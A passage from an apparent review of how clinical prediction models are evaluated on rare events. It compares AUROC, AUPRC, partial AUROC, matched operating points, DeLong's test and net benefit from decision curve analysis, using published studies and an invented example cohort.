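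### The argument that AUROC makes models look too good

Saito and Rehmsmeier gave the best-known argument against relying on ROC curves when events are rare. In their simulations, one classifier identified 500 of 1,000 positives with 160 false positives among 1,000 negatives. With 10,000 negatives, the same point on the ROC curve meant 1,600 false positives. Precision fell from about 75% to 25%, but the ROC plot looked the same. They argue that readers tend to misjudge such plots because a specificity of 84% seems good regardless of the number of negatives.

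They also simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC of 0.8. One ranked many more positives near the top, and its AUPRC was higher. Then they retested published software that searches genomes for microRNA genes, on a dataset with 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886 against 0.772 for MiRFinder, but MiRFinder had about twice the AUPRC (0.106 against 0.054). A laboratory that can test only the top candidates would probably do better with MiRFinder.

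Ventura and colleagues recently used two Covid-19 models to argue that a model with a high AUROC can still miss most patients who have the outcome. They trained and tested the models by ten-fold cross-validation on data from 41 Brazilian hospitals. The AUROC was 0.928 for dialysis, which 9.5% of the patients needed, and 0.945 for death, which occurred in 18.0%. Yet at a threshold of 0.5, the dialysis model missed almost two thirds of the patients who needed dialysis. Ventura and colleagues add that the AUROC is the main measure reported for 23 of 26 Covid-19 models in a widely used clinical reference.

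A lower threshold would have found most of the dialysis patients, which weakens the argument. The table adds the precision at each threshold.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.372 | 0.966 | 0.539 |
| 30% | 0.563 | 0.936 | 0.480 |
| 20% | 0.701 | 0.910 | 0.449 |
| 10% | 0.837 | 0.868 | 0.400 |

The high AUROC correctly indicates that the model separates the two groups well. It doesn't show that six in ten alarms would be false at the 10% threshold, or that the predicted risks were too extreme (the calibration slope was 0.60). On a precision-recall plot, chance is a horizontal line at the prevalence, here 0.095, and the model's precision was at least four times that at every threshold in the table. Ventura and colleagues describe the precision-recall curve for dialysis as close to random because it approaches the diagonal, but the diagonal represents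 chance on a ROC plot, not a precision-recall plot.

They also tried balancing the training data. For death, one form of undersampling cut the gap between sensitivity and specificity from 0.230 to 0.043, while the AUROC hardly changed (0.945 to 0.941). They see this as an improvement that the AUROC failed to reflect. A simpler explanation is that balancing mostly shifted the threshold, as it does in logistic regression, and left the ranking almost unchanged. Another form of undersampling made the ranking worse, cutting F1 from 0.721 to 0.345 and the AUROC from 0.945 to 0.809, which is a large fall for an AUROC.

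*Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* similarly describes the AUPRC as essential for judging clinical usefulness. Its models predicted HER2, a protein that guides treatment, from microscope images of tumours. About 21% of the slides were positive. The AUROCs were 0.71 to 0.74, which the paper describes as marginally functional, while the AUPRCs of 0.41 to 0.45 showed only a modest gain over chance. But if the scores for positive and negative slides follow equally wide bell curves, an AUROC of 0.73 at a prevalence of 21% implies an average precision of about 0.43. In that case, the AUPRC adds no information beyond the AUROC and the prevalence. The paper also reports a sensitivity of 0.07 to 0.08 at the default threshold.

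### The defence of AUROC

The AUROC measures how well a model separates cases from non-cases. Van Calster and colleagues see no reason to call it misleading, and say critics fault it for not measuring something else. An AUROC, however high, doesn't show that a model is useful, whether the event is rare or common. They object to the AUPRC because it has no clear interpretation, depends on prevalence and ignores true negatives, which they say mixes discrimination with clinical usefulness.

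As with F-beta, the point about true negatives is weaker when both models are tested on the same patients. A more serious objection is that average precision has no clear interpretation. A doctor can understand the AUROC as the share of correctly ordered pairs, but there is no equally simple way to explain an average precision of 0.17.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out exactly how the two areas differ. Take each case's score in turn as the threshold, and record the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) and the share of all patients flagged. Then

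AUROC = 1 − average of the false-positive rates

AUPRC = 1 − share of non-cases × average of (false-positive rate / share flagged).

For the ten patients, the false-positive rates are 0, 1/7 and 4/7, and the shares flagged are 1/10, 3/10 and 7/10. The formulas give an AUROC of 0.76 and an AUPRC of 0.70, as before. The AUPRC divides by the share flagged, so a false alarm counts for more near the top of the list, where the model has flagged few patients.

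McDermott and colleagues proved that correcting any wrongly ordered pair of neighbours in a model's ranking raises the AUROC by the same amount, but raises the AUPRC more when the pair is higher in the ranking. The ten patients include two such pairs.

| | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| After swapping the patients at 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| After swapping the patients at 0.22 and 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

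This result holds whether or not the event is rare. The AUPRC suits users who will act only on the highest-ranked cases, such as chemists choosing a few molecules for expensive tests. In cancer screening, where the aim is to miss almost nobody, the mistakes that matter are further down the list. McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUROC for screening, but it is only less unsuitable than the AUPRC, because it gives those mistakes no extra weight either.

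The AUPRC can also favour groups in which the event is more common, because those patients fill the top of the risk ranking. In one simulation, two groups had prevalences of 5% and 1%, and each step kept the best of 15 small random changes to the ranking. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups. Choosing by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group but made it worse in the 1% group. Results on four real datasets were mixed when the two groups had similar prevalences, but the bias grew with the difference in prevalence.

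The belief that AUPRC is better than AUROC for rare events has spread with little support. McDermott and colleagues found it in 424 papers, of which 167 cited no source and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most common citation was a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, which recommends looking at the precision-recall curve but doesn't say that the area under it is the better measure.

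### What is mathematics and what is a choice

Richardson and colleagues repeated the simulations of Saito and Rehmsmeier and confirmed that precision changes with the ratio of negatives to positives while the ROC curve stays the same. At one point on the ROC curve, precision was 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. Saito and Rehmsmeier conclude that the ROC curve conceals poor performance, but Richardson and colleagues conclude that it describes the classifier, while the precision-recall curve describes the classifier on one particular dataset.

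Both descriptions are correct, and which one a reader needs depends on the question. Someone comparing results from hospitals with different prevalences needs a measure that prevalence doesn't affect. Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, compared 18 measures across 156 simulated scenarios and found that the AUROC varied least with prevalence. A hospital deciding whether its staff could cope with the alarms needs the precision at the threshold it will use, not an average over all thresholds. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* points out that neither the area under the ROC curve nor the area under the precision-recall curve shows how much work false alarms would create.

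One criticism of the AUROC is valid. The ROC curve is stable only if added non-cases resemble the existing ones, and an event is often rare because a dataset includes many people who were never at much risk. Suppose a team adds 5,000 healthy people to the invented cohort and model A ranks them all below every case. Its AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.98, although it ranks the original 500 patients no better than before. Its average precision stays at 0.17. Richardson and colleagues found the same pattern when they added easy negatives to real antibody data. They argue that the AUROC correctly reflects the easier task. That is true, but a doctor who wants to know how well the model ranks patients who already look ill would learn little from the 0.98.

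Reporting the areas under both curves is a reasonable compromise. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* uses the AUROC to compare outcomes that occur at different rates, and average precision to show how well the model concentrates true cases among its highest-risk predictions.

### What one number leaves out

When two ROC curves cross, as those of models C and D do, comparing areas under the curve can't show which model suits a given purpose. C and D have equal AUROCs, but in large samples their average precisions would be about 0.46 and 0.08, so a hospital that chose by average precision would pick C even if it needed D.

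The AUROC also includes thresholds that no clinic would use. About three fifths of the area under model A's ROC curve comes from thresholds at which more than half of the non-cases would be false alarms. If two models differ only at those thresholds, the one with the higher AUROC is no better in practice.

With 25 cases, the ROC curve rises in steps of 4 percentage points, and moving a single case from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUROC by 0.04. Average precision is even more sensitive to the order of the highest-ranked patients. If the top two are a case and a non-case, swapping them changes the AUROC by only 1/11,875 but changes average precision by 0.02, more than a tenth of model A's 0.17. A small difference in average precision between two models may therefore be due to one or two patients.

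### The partial AUROC

Researchers who care about only part of the ROC curve can measure the area under that part. Richardson and colleagues recommend the area up to a false-positive rate of 0.1 for users interested in the top of the ranking. Dividing this area by 0.1 gives the average sensitivity over specificities from 0.9 to 1, which is about 0.24 for model A and 0.09 for model B. Software often rescales the area so that a model that ranks at random scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

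Unlike the AUPRC, the partial AUROC doesn't change with prevalence if the score distributions stay the same. In the antibody data, the leading model's AUROC was only 0.02 higher than a simple rule's (0.89 against 0.87), but its rescaled partial AUROC was 0.07 higher.

Van Calster and colleagues object that the limit has no basis in decision theory. Requiring a sensitivity of at least 90% can lead to very different risk thresholds, depending on the model and the prevalence, and so to very different numbers of false alarms per case found. A limit on the false-positive rate has the same problem. At a rate of 0.1, model A finds about 10 of the 25 cases in the invented cohort and raises about five false alarms for each. If the prevalence were 0.5%, the same rate would mean about 50 false alarms for each case found.

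The usual false-positive limit of 0.1 can also be far too high. Richardson and colleagues give the example of a researcher who can afford to test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies, and they suggest choosing a model by its partial AUROC up to 0.1. The budget would run out at a false-positive rate of about 0.001, so nearly all of that area would come from thresholds that select more antibodies than the researcher could test. A team that sets the limit after seeing the curves can also choose one that favours its own model.

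### Testing the difference between two AUROCs

The usual test for two models on the same patients comes from DeLong and colleagues. For each case, the analyst calculates the share of non-cases that rank below it under model A, and subtracts the same share under model B. For each non-case, the analyst does the same with the share of cases that rank above it. The averages of these differences both equal the difference in AUROC, and their spread gives its variance:

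variance = (variance among cases / number of cases) + (variance among non-cases / number of non-cases).

Dividing the difference in AUROC by the square root of this variance gives a statistic that approximately follows a standard normal distribution if the models are equally good. Because the analyst subtracts within each patient, the test accounts for some patients being hard for both models. In the invented cohort, the first term is divided by 25 and the second by 475, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from the cases.

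The true AUROCs of A and B differ by 0.18. If the models' errors are unrelated, the AUROC test would detect this difference in about 64% of cohorts like the invented one, compared with 36% for the exact McNemar test on sensitivity. The AUROC test detects it more often because it uses each case's position in the whole ranking, not just which side of a threshold the case falls on. If the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the AUROC test would detect the difference in about 90% of such cohorts.

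Few published comparisons involve a model as weak as B. Two models with AUROCs near 0.76, compared on 25 cases, must truly differ by about 0.13 to have an 80% chance of a significant result if their estimates have a correlation of 0.5, or by about 0.08 if the correlation is 0.8. The Vietnamese heart-failure study had only 13 deaths, so the difference of 0.029 between its random forest and point score was far too small to detect.

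*Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026) gives the sample sizes needed to compare two tests when one has an AUROC of 0.80 and there are equal numbers of cases and non-cases. Detecting an improvement of 0.10 requires 36 to 142 people in each group, depending on the type of data and the correlation between the tests. Detecting an improvement of 0.02 requires 909 to 3,709. With 19 non-cases for every case, roughly half as many cases would be enough, but detecting an improvement of 0.02 would still require at least about 9,000 patients in total.

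The software package *pROC* has a bootstrap test for comparing partial AUROCs. It resamples the cases and non-cases separately, 2,000 times by default, and recalculates the difference between the models each time. The test statistic is the observed difference divided by the standard deviation of the resampled differences. Separate resampling ensures that every sample from the invented cohort contains 25 cases, although some will be duplicates.

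DeLong's test assumes that the team finishes training both models before testing them on independent patients, as *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* stresses. In small studies, researchers often apply it to cross-validated predictions instead. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, measured the effect by comparing pairs of models constructed to be equally good. A valid test would report a significant difference 5% of the time. DeLong's test reported one 21% of the time after one round of ten-fold cross-validation and 77% of the time after 30 rounds. Zeng, Li and colleagues propose a test that repeatedly splits the data in half to obtain pairs of independent results, but each half of the invented cohort would contain only 12 or 13 cases.

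## Fixed operating points and net benefit

The areas under ROC and precision-recall curves average over many thresholds, but a hospital uses only one. To compare two models at the thresholds they would be used at, a team can adjust those thresholds until, for example, both models raise the same number of alerts, and then see which finds more cases. Or the team can decide how many false alarms one missed case is worth and score both models with that weight. Unlike matching, weighting requires a judgment about how harmful each kind of error is, but it also shows whether either model is worth using.

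### Matching two models on one quantity

The table shows three ways to match models A and B in the invented cohort.

| What is equal | Limit it represents | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity (0.79) | Harm or expense of false alarms | 14 cases found | 8 cases found |
| Sensitivity (0.73) | Tolerance for missed cases | 164 false alarms | 294 false alarms |
| Alerts (50 patients) | Staff, beds or scanner time | 9 cases found | 4 cases found |

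To match on specificity, the analyst ranks the non-cases by each model's score and sets that model's threshold so that 21% of them score above it. Matching on sensitivity works the same way with the cases. To match on alerts, the analyst ranks all the patients and flags the top 50, which doesn't require knowing their outcomes. Each model gets its own threshold, in its own units, so the method also works for point scores and poorly calibrated models.

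When two models find the same number of cases or raise the same number of alerts, which one is better at that point doesn't depend on how missed cases are weighed against false alarms. If they find the same number of cases, the one with fewer false alarms is better. If they raise the same number of alerts, each extra case one of them finds also means one fewer false alarm. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, which compares alarm systems for cardiac intensive care, notes that any system can cut its alerts by detecting fewer patients, which is the basic reason for matching. But if the models' curves cross, as those of models C and D do, a different model can be better at another point.

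### Matching on the test patients

Using the test patients' outcomes to match models brings back some of the error that comes from choosing a threshold on test data. For a sensitivity of 80% in the invented cohort, the threshold is the 20th highest score among the cases, so it depends on a single patient's score.

The scores of the 25 cases divide the scale into 26 gaps, and a new case is equally likely to fall into any of them. Twenty of the gaps are above the threshold, so sensitivity on new patients will average 20/26, or 0.77, slightly below the 0.80 that the team would report. The 95% range for a single study is 0.59 to 0.91, which for model A corresponds to about 105 to 300 false alarms.

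Setting the thresholds on the evaluation data gives both models the same small advantage, so the comparison is more trustworthy than the individual figures. But each threshold depends on a different patient's score, so a comparison "at 80% sensitivity" may be between models whose true sensitivities are 0.70 and 0.85. Matching on specificity is much steadier when events are rare because it uses the 475 non-cases, and matching on alerts avoids this selection error because it doesn't use outcomes. A team can also set the thresholds on other data and accept an approximate match. Yang and colleagues did this, aiming for a specificity of at least 0.80 and getting about 0.79.

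### Six early warning scores

In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues compared six scores that warn of deterioration on hospital wards, using 362,926 stays at seven sites in the Yale New Haven system. In 4.6% of the stays, the patient died on a ward or went from a ward to intensive care. Three scores are commercial AI products: eCART, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index. The other three, NEWS, NEWS2 and MEWS, are point scores that staff can add up by hand.

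The researchers matched the other scores to NEWS as they recommend, using sensitivity at the lower NEWS threshold (a score of 5) and specificity at the higher one (a score of 7). The figures are for deterioration within 24 hours of a reading.

| Score | Positive predictive value at a sensitivity of about 50% | Sensitivity at a specificity of about 98% |
|---|---|---|
| eCART | 17.3% | 42.5% |
| NEWS | 9.5% | 31.5% |
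| NEWS2 | 8.7% | 30.5% |
| MEWS | 8.2% | 27.6% |
| Rothman Index | 6.9% | 27.9% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 6.3% | 24.2% |

At the lower threshold, eCART raised about five false alarms for each true one, NEWS between nine and ten, and the Epic index 15. NEWS, a simple point score, therefore did better than two of the three AI products.

MEWS is hard to match to the other scores on sensitivity because it takes only whole numbers. Its closest available threshold had a sensitivity of 43.7%, while the other scores were between 50% and 52%. Its positive predictive value was higher than that of the Rothman and Epic indices, but Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that its stricter threshold may explain this.

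The match also applies only to single readings. A patient has many readings during a stay, and any of them can trigger an alert. Counted by stay, NEWS at its lower threshold flagged 84% of the patients who deteriorated and the Rothman Index only 71%, so their sensitivities no longer matched. The comparison of eCART with NEWS was less affected. At the lower threshold, eCART missed 66 more of the 16,693 deteriorations but alerted on 41,540 fewer patients. At the higher threshold, it detected 1,473 more deteriorations with 4,809 fewer alerts. At that threshold, eCART also gave its warning a median of 11 hours before the event, compared with one hour for the Epic index, a difference that sensitivity and specificity don't measure.

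The researchers tied every threshold to NEWS, which left them little room to favour a product. This matters because the paper's affiliations include AgileMD, the company that obtained clearance from US regulators for eCART. The conditions were still not quite equal, because the hospitals had calculated the Rothman and Epic scores live, and staff who saw them may have acted on them, while the researchers calculated the other four afterwards.

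### The same sensitivity at four health systems

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the Epic Sepsis Model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. With both versions set to a sensitivity of 60% at each site, the positive predictive value was 0.13 to 0.26 for the new version and 0.07 to 0.14 for the old one.

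The new version reached a sensitivity of 60% at a cut-off score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a shared cut-off would have compared very different operating points. But even at the same sensitivity, the number of false alarms per true alarm varied by site, from about three in Oregon to almost seven in Michigan.

Wong and colleagues chose thresholds to match sensitivity on the same patients they used for testing. This makes little difference here because every site had at least 1,345 sepsis cases, and the widest confidence interval for sensitivity was 0.57 to 0.62. As with the early warning scores, the match depended on the unit of analysis. For individual predictions of sepsis within the next four hours, sensitivity at the same thresholds ranged from 0.25 to 0.44.

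### A sensitivity floor for Ugandan children

Some teams choose the threshold they would use in practice by setting a minimum sensitivity. In *Admission photoplethysmography-based mortality prediction in hospitalized Ugandan children*, Rahimi, Wiens and colleagues (2026) wanted to identify children with infections who were likely to die. Their models used only a one-minute recording from a pulse oximeter, a clip that measures blood oxygen and pulse. The researchers required a sensitivity of at least 80%. The results below are for their random forest, averaged over 30 test folds.

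| | Under 6 months | 6 to 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| Children (deaths) | 2,433 (170) | 3,449 (142) |
| Average risk threshold | about 0.05 | about 0.03 |
| Sensitivity | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Specificity | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The same floor produced different thresholds in the two groups. At a threshold of 0.05, one missed death counts as much as 19 false alarms, and at 0.03 it counts as much as 32. The difference comes from how common death was and how well the models worked, not from any decision that a death should weigh more in the older group.

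The team probably set the thresholds on the test folds. The confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 0.82 in both age groups and for all four types of model. A test fold in the younger group contained 34 deaths, and 28 of 34, or 0.82, is the smallest share that meets the floor. Thresholds carried over from the training folds would have missed the floor in some test folds. Because sensitivity stays above the floor, the uncertainty appears in the specificity, which for the random forest ranged from 0.29 to 0.61 in the younger children.

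### Is a minimum sensitivity a sound rule?

Van Calster and colleagues reject a minimum sensitivity for the same reason they reject the partial AUROC. A minimum sensitivity has no basis in decision analysis, because the risk threshold it implies varies with specificity and prevalence. The table shows how far this threshold moves for Model A when sensitivity stays at 80% and only the share of patients who have the event changes.

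| Prevalence | Risk threshold | False alarms equal to one missed case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 139 |
| 5% | 3.6% | 27 |
| 20% | 15% | 6 |

The risk threshold that gives a fixed sensitivity also depends on how well the model separates cases from non-cases. In the invented cohort, a model that separated them twice as widely as model A would reach 80% sensitivity at a risk threshold of 6.7%. At that threshold, one missed case counts as much as 14 false alarms.

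People who run screening and warning systems can defend a floor on practical grounds, because it is easy to state and audit and works for scores that aren't probabilities. Such conventions are common. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* reports that earlier work on warning scores aimed for a positive predictive value of 10% to 20%. Positive predictive value can also mislead, because it is an average over everyone flagged. At a risk threshold of 5%, Model A has a positive predictive value of about 10%, which means about nine false alarms per case on average, but there are 19 per case among the flagged patients closest to the threshold.

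Limited capacity is a better reason to fix an operating point. If nurses can see only 50 patients, a model that flags 164 can't deliver its full benefit. Supporters of decision analysis accept this. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) recalculated the value of a hypothetical model for admission to intensive care when only three beds were free, and found that the constraint changed the best strategy. Hospitals can base a limit on alerts on their measured capacity, whereas a sensitivity floor of 80% is usually just a round number. Such a floor can still be used to compare two models on equal terms, but it is a poor way to decide whom to treat.

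### Deriving the threshold from harms and benefits

Decision analysis starts with the consequences of treatment. Suppose treating a patient who has the event does an amount of good B compared with not treating, and treating a patient who doesn't have it does an amount of harm H. If a patient's risk is p, the expected gain from treatment is

p × B − (1 − p) × H.

This is positive when

p/(1 − p) > H/B.

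Treatment is therefore worthwhile when the odds of the event exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the benefit of a true positive. The threshold t is the risk at which the odds equal this ratio. If a true positive does 19 times as much good as a false positive does harm, the odds at the threshold are 1 to 19 and t is 5%. "Treatment" can be any action, such as a blood test or closer observation, and a milder action usually has a lower threshold.

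The benefit B is the difference between treating a case and leaving it untreated, so it already includes the harm of a missed case. The formula therefore needs only one ratio, which doctors and patients can discuss before anyone looks at the data.

### Net benefit for models A and B

Net benefit applies the same ratio to a whole group of n patients:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

It counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, converted into true positives at the exchange rate that the threshold implies. *Robust Decision Curve Analysis for Survival Risk Prediction Models* (2026) gives an equivalent form that shows where sensitivity and specificity come in:

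net benefit = prevalence × sensitivity − (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) × t/(1 − t).

At a 5% threshold, model A should find 17.3 cases in the invented cohort and raise 147 false alarms. This threshold weights 19 false alarms as equal to one case found, so the false alarms offset 7.7 cases. That leaves 9.6 cases, which divided by the 500 patients gives a net benefit of 0.019. The table also gives the results at the F2 thresholds, using the same weighting.

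| Model and threshold | Cases found | False alarms | Sensitivity | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 5% | 17.3 | 147 | 0.69 | 0.019 |
| B at 5% | 14.0 | 209 | 0.56 | 0.006 |
| A at its F2 threshold (6.7%) | 14.3 | 98 | 0.57 | 0.018 |
| B at its F2 threshold (4.4%) | 18.2 | 294 | 0.73 | 0.005 |

At the F2 thresholds, B has the higher sensitivity but less than a third of A's net benefit. B produces 196 more false alarms than A, which lower its net benefit but don't affect its sensitivity.

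Moving from the 5% threshold to the F2 threshold reduces each model's net benefit very little. The patients whose classification changes have risks close to 5%, where treating and not treating are about equally good. A slightly wrong threshold therefore has little effect on net benefit, even when it changes sensitivity a lot.

A net benefit of 0.019 is equivalent to finding 19 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. The maximum here is 0.05, the prevalence. If staff could see only 50 patients, A's net benefit would fall to about 0.014 and B's to 0.003.

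### Decision curves and the two baselines

A model also has to beat two strategies that need no model, treating everyone and treating nobody. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis With Bayesdca* gives an example of when each is sensible. Doctors may treat every suspected aggressive cancer because missing one would be devastating. They may choose not to operate on any stable, noncancerous brain tumour because the surgery is riskier than the disease. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. Treating everyone has a net benefit of prevalence − (1 − prevalence) × t/(1 − t), which is positive when the threshold t is below the prevalence and negative when it is above.

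A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold for each model and both baselines. Changing the threshold changes both the weight on false positives and which patients are classified as positive. The table gives net benefit per 1,000 patients at points on these curves for the invented cohort.

| Threshold | Model A | Model B | Treat everyone | Treat nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33 | 31 | 31 | 0 |
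| 3% | 27 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | −56 | 0 |
| 20% | 3 | 0 | −188 | 0 |

Model A has a higher net benefit than both baselines at every threshold considered. Model B is useful only at thresholds near 5%. At 3%, a hospital could do almost exactly as well by treating everyone, and at 10% it could do without Model B.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests reading the vertical axis as "benefit" and the horizontal axis as "preference". Someone who worries more about missing a case looks further left. A model's performance matters only within the range of reasonable preferences. In the ovarian tumour study, clinicians from several countries settled on thresholds from 5% to 40%, so a model that did well only at 60% would have been no use to them.

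Comparing models with the baselines can change the conclusion drawn from AUROC. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of two models for deciding which men with a raised PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, need a biopsy. One model had the higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. Neither was better than biopsying every man unless the risk threshold for biopsy was above 30%, and few men would wait for a risk that high.

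*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a model beats treating nobody if the event rate among the patients it flags is above the threshold, and beats treating everyone if the event rate among those it does not flag is below the threshold. The Ugandan random forest met both conditions in the younger children at a threshold of 5%, since about 10% of the flagged children died and about 3% of the rest.

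Its net benefit there was about 0.03, compared with 0.021 for treating every child as high risk. Rahimi and colleagues convert the gain into 171 fewer false positives per 1,000 children, with no increase in errors among those at high risk. This figure is a net equivalent of what happened, which is that the model avoided about 409 false positives per 1,000 children but missed about 12 deaths. Counting each missed death as 19 false positives cancels most of the reduction and leaves roughly the published number. A doctor deciding whether to use the model needs to know about the 12 missed deaths.

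### When people disagree about costs

People judge the ratio of harm to benefit differently, and Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if the threshold is not tied to real harms and benefits.

Model A has a higher ROC curve than B throughout, so if both are calibrated, A's net benefit is at least as high as B's at any threshold. People who weigh missed cases and false alarms differently can therefore still agree on A. The ROC curves of C and D cross, so the choice between them depends on that weighting. If both give calibrated risks, D has the higher net benefit below a threshold of 5%, and C has the higher net benefit above it. A hospital that considers a missed case worse than 19 false alarms should choose D, and one that considers it less bad than that should choose C.

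### Miscalibration and net benefit

Net benefit uses the predicted risks as they stand, so miscalibration lowers it. Earlier, tripling model B's predicted odds made it look far more sensitive than A at a shared threshold of 10%. At that threshold, the net benefit is −0.044 for this version of B and 0.009 for A. Only about 5% of the patients this version of B flags have the event. Net benefit is positive only if more than 10% do, so using the model would be worse than treating nobody.

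The same error would also lower the net benefit of the better model, A. If A's predicted odds were three times too high, its net benefit at 10% would be −0.006, slightly below the zero of a calibrated B. B would then be the better choice for a hospital that must use both models as they are, but a hospital that can recalibrate A would get a clearly higher net benefit from A. A low net benefit doesn't show whether a model ranks patients poorly or is miscalibrated.

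Expected cost, a related measure, ignores calibration. The analyst assigns a cost to each kind of error and picks the threshold with the lowest total cost, whatever predicted risk it corresponds to. When Van Calster and colleagues gave a missed cancer nine times the cost of a false alarm, the best threshold for their ovarian tumour model was 6% rather than the 10% implied by that ratio. The lower threshold compensates for the model's low predicted risks. Matched operating points also ignore calibration. With 25 events, however, searching for the lowest-cost threshold makes the result optimistic, as does choosing any threshold on the test data.

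### Few events and the dispute over confidence intervals

Net benefit is as imprecise as the sensitivity used to calculate it. At a 5% threshold, the true difference in net benefit between A and B is 0.013. If the models' errors are unrelated, the 95% margin of error for that difference in the invented cohort is about 0.014, so fewer than half of such studies would find a significant difference.

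Vickers and colleagues argue that this shouldn't stop anyone from choosing A. They compare the choice to taking one of two buses to a station. If one has arrived on time on 70% of trips and the other on 67%, a traveller should take the first, even if the difference is far from statistically significant, because they have to take one of them, just as a patient in the clinic needs a decision that day.

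Their main example is a model for prostate biopsies, tested on 600 men, a quarter of whom had high-grade cancer. At a threshold of 10%, the model's net benefit was 0.1674, compared with 0.1574 for biopsying everyone. The gain is equivalent to avoiding nine biopsies per 100 men without missing more cancers. But the confidence interval for the difference just included zero (p = 0.058). Testing the difference reliably would take four or five times as many men at this threshold, and about 12,000 men at a threshold of 7.5%. Comparing two models, where differences are usually smaller, could take 10,000 or more even at 10%. Requiring statistical significance before a model is used would keep useful models out of clinics for years.

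Others favor reporting the intervals. Vickers and colleagues quote an editorial by Kerr and colleagues, who say that policy makers need some measure of uncertainty and that it matters most when the current policy is to treat nobody. Hoessly also advises showing the uncertainty. The method's inventors once gave similar advice in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, which recommends choosing a few key thresholds and using at least 1,000 bootstrap samples to calculate an interval for the difference between two models at each.

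The invented cohort supports part of each position. A would have the higher observed net benefit in about 97% of such studies, so choosing the model with the higher observed value would nearly always be right, even though the difference would fail to reach significance in more than half of them. But B is an unusually weak model. When two models are nearly equal, each has close to an even chance of having the higher observed net benefit. The bus example also assumes that the choices are otherwise alike, whereas a hospital that already has one model must pay to install and maintain another.

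*Pituitary volume as a permissive morphological threshold for hypothalamic-pituitary-gonadal axis activation* is a more typical case. It tested whether adding the size of the pituitary gland improves a clinical model that predicts whether a child's puberty hormones have become active. The difference in net benefit was negative at thresholds of 0.20 and 0.50 and positive at 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70. Choosing the model with the higher net benefit at each threshold would mean measuring the gland for a doctor who acts at a risk of 40% but not for one who acts at 50%. These data can't support that distinction, because the interval around every difference included zero.

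Vickers and colleagues do see a use for uncertainty in deciding whether more research is needed. If the lower end of the interval is only trivially below zero, they would adopt the model without further research. If the interval includes substantial harm, they would still use the model for now but collect more data. With 25 events, the interval will often include substantial harm.

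## What a study should report, and how to re-read one that did not

Many papers don't give enough information for a reader to match two models' operating points, test the difference between the models or calculate their net benefit. Reporting guidelines cover some of the missing information, and readers can sometimes work out more from the results table.

### What the guidelines require

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024) is a checklist for researchers who develop or test a clinical prediction model, with 27 main items and 52 subitems. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is for people who judge such studies, and has 16 questions on how a team developed a model and 18 on how it tested one. For studies of diagnostic accuracy, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds 18 new or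 modified items to the STARD 2015 checklist.

The table lists the parts of TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI that matter most for comparing models on rare events.

| | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI, on testing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | "how the thresholds were identified" (item 15) | No question |
| Calibration | One example of what to measure (item 12e) | One example of what to measure (question 4.7) |
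| Uncertainty | Results "with confidence intervals" (item 23a), number of events in each analysis (item 21) | Whether "the sample size was reasonable" (question 4.2) |
| Balancing the data | Why and how, and any recalibration afterwards (item 13) | Whether the test data kept their real balance (question 4.4) |
| Comparing models | Measures used "to compare multiple models" (item 12e) | No question |

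Item 15 applies only to studies that develop a model, so no item requires a hospital that tests two existing models at its own thresholds to explain those thresholds. STARD 2015 is stricter. According to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*, researchers should define their cut-offs and give reasons for them, "distinguishing prespecified from exploratory". Readers can use that distinction to judge whether the reported accuracy is likely to be optimistic.

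TRIPOD+AI lets researchers choose their performance measures. Under item 12e, they should "specify all measures and plots used (and their rationale)", with discrimination, calibration and clinical utility as examples. A team could therefore follow the checklist and still compare models A and B on sensitivity at two different F2 thresholds, as long as it described the thresholds and gave its reasons. Any reporting guideline has this limit. Collins, who helped lead the work on TRIPOD+AI, describes the aim in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction model studies using artificial intelligence* (2025) as giving readers enough information to "reach their own conclusions about the results".

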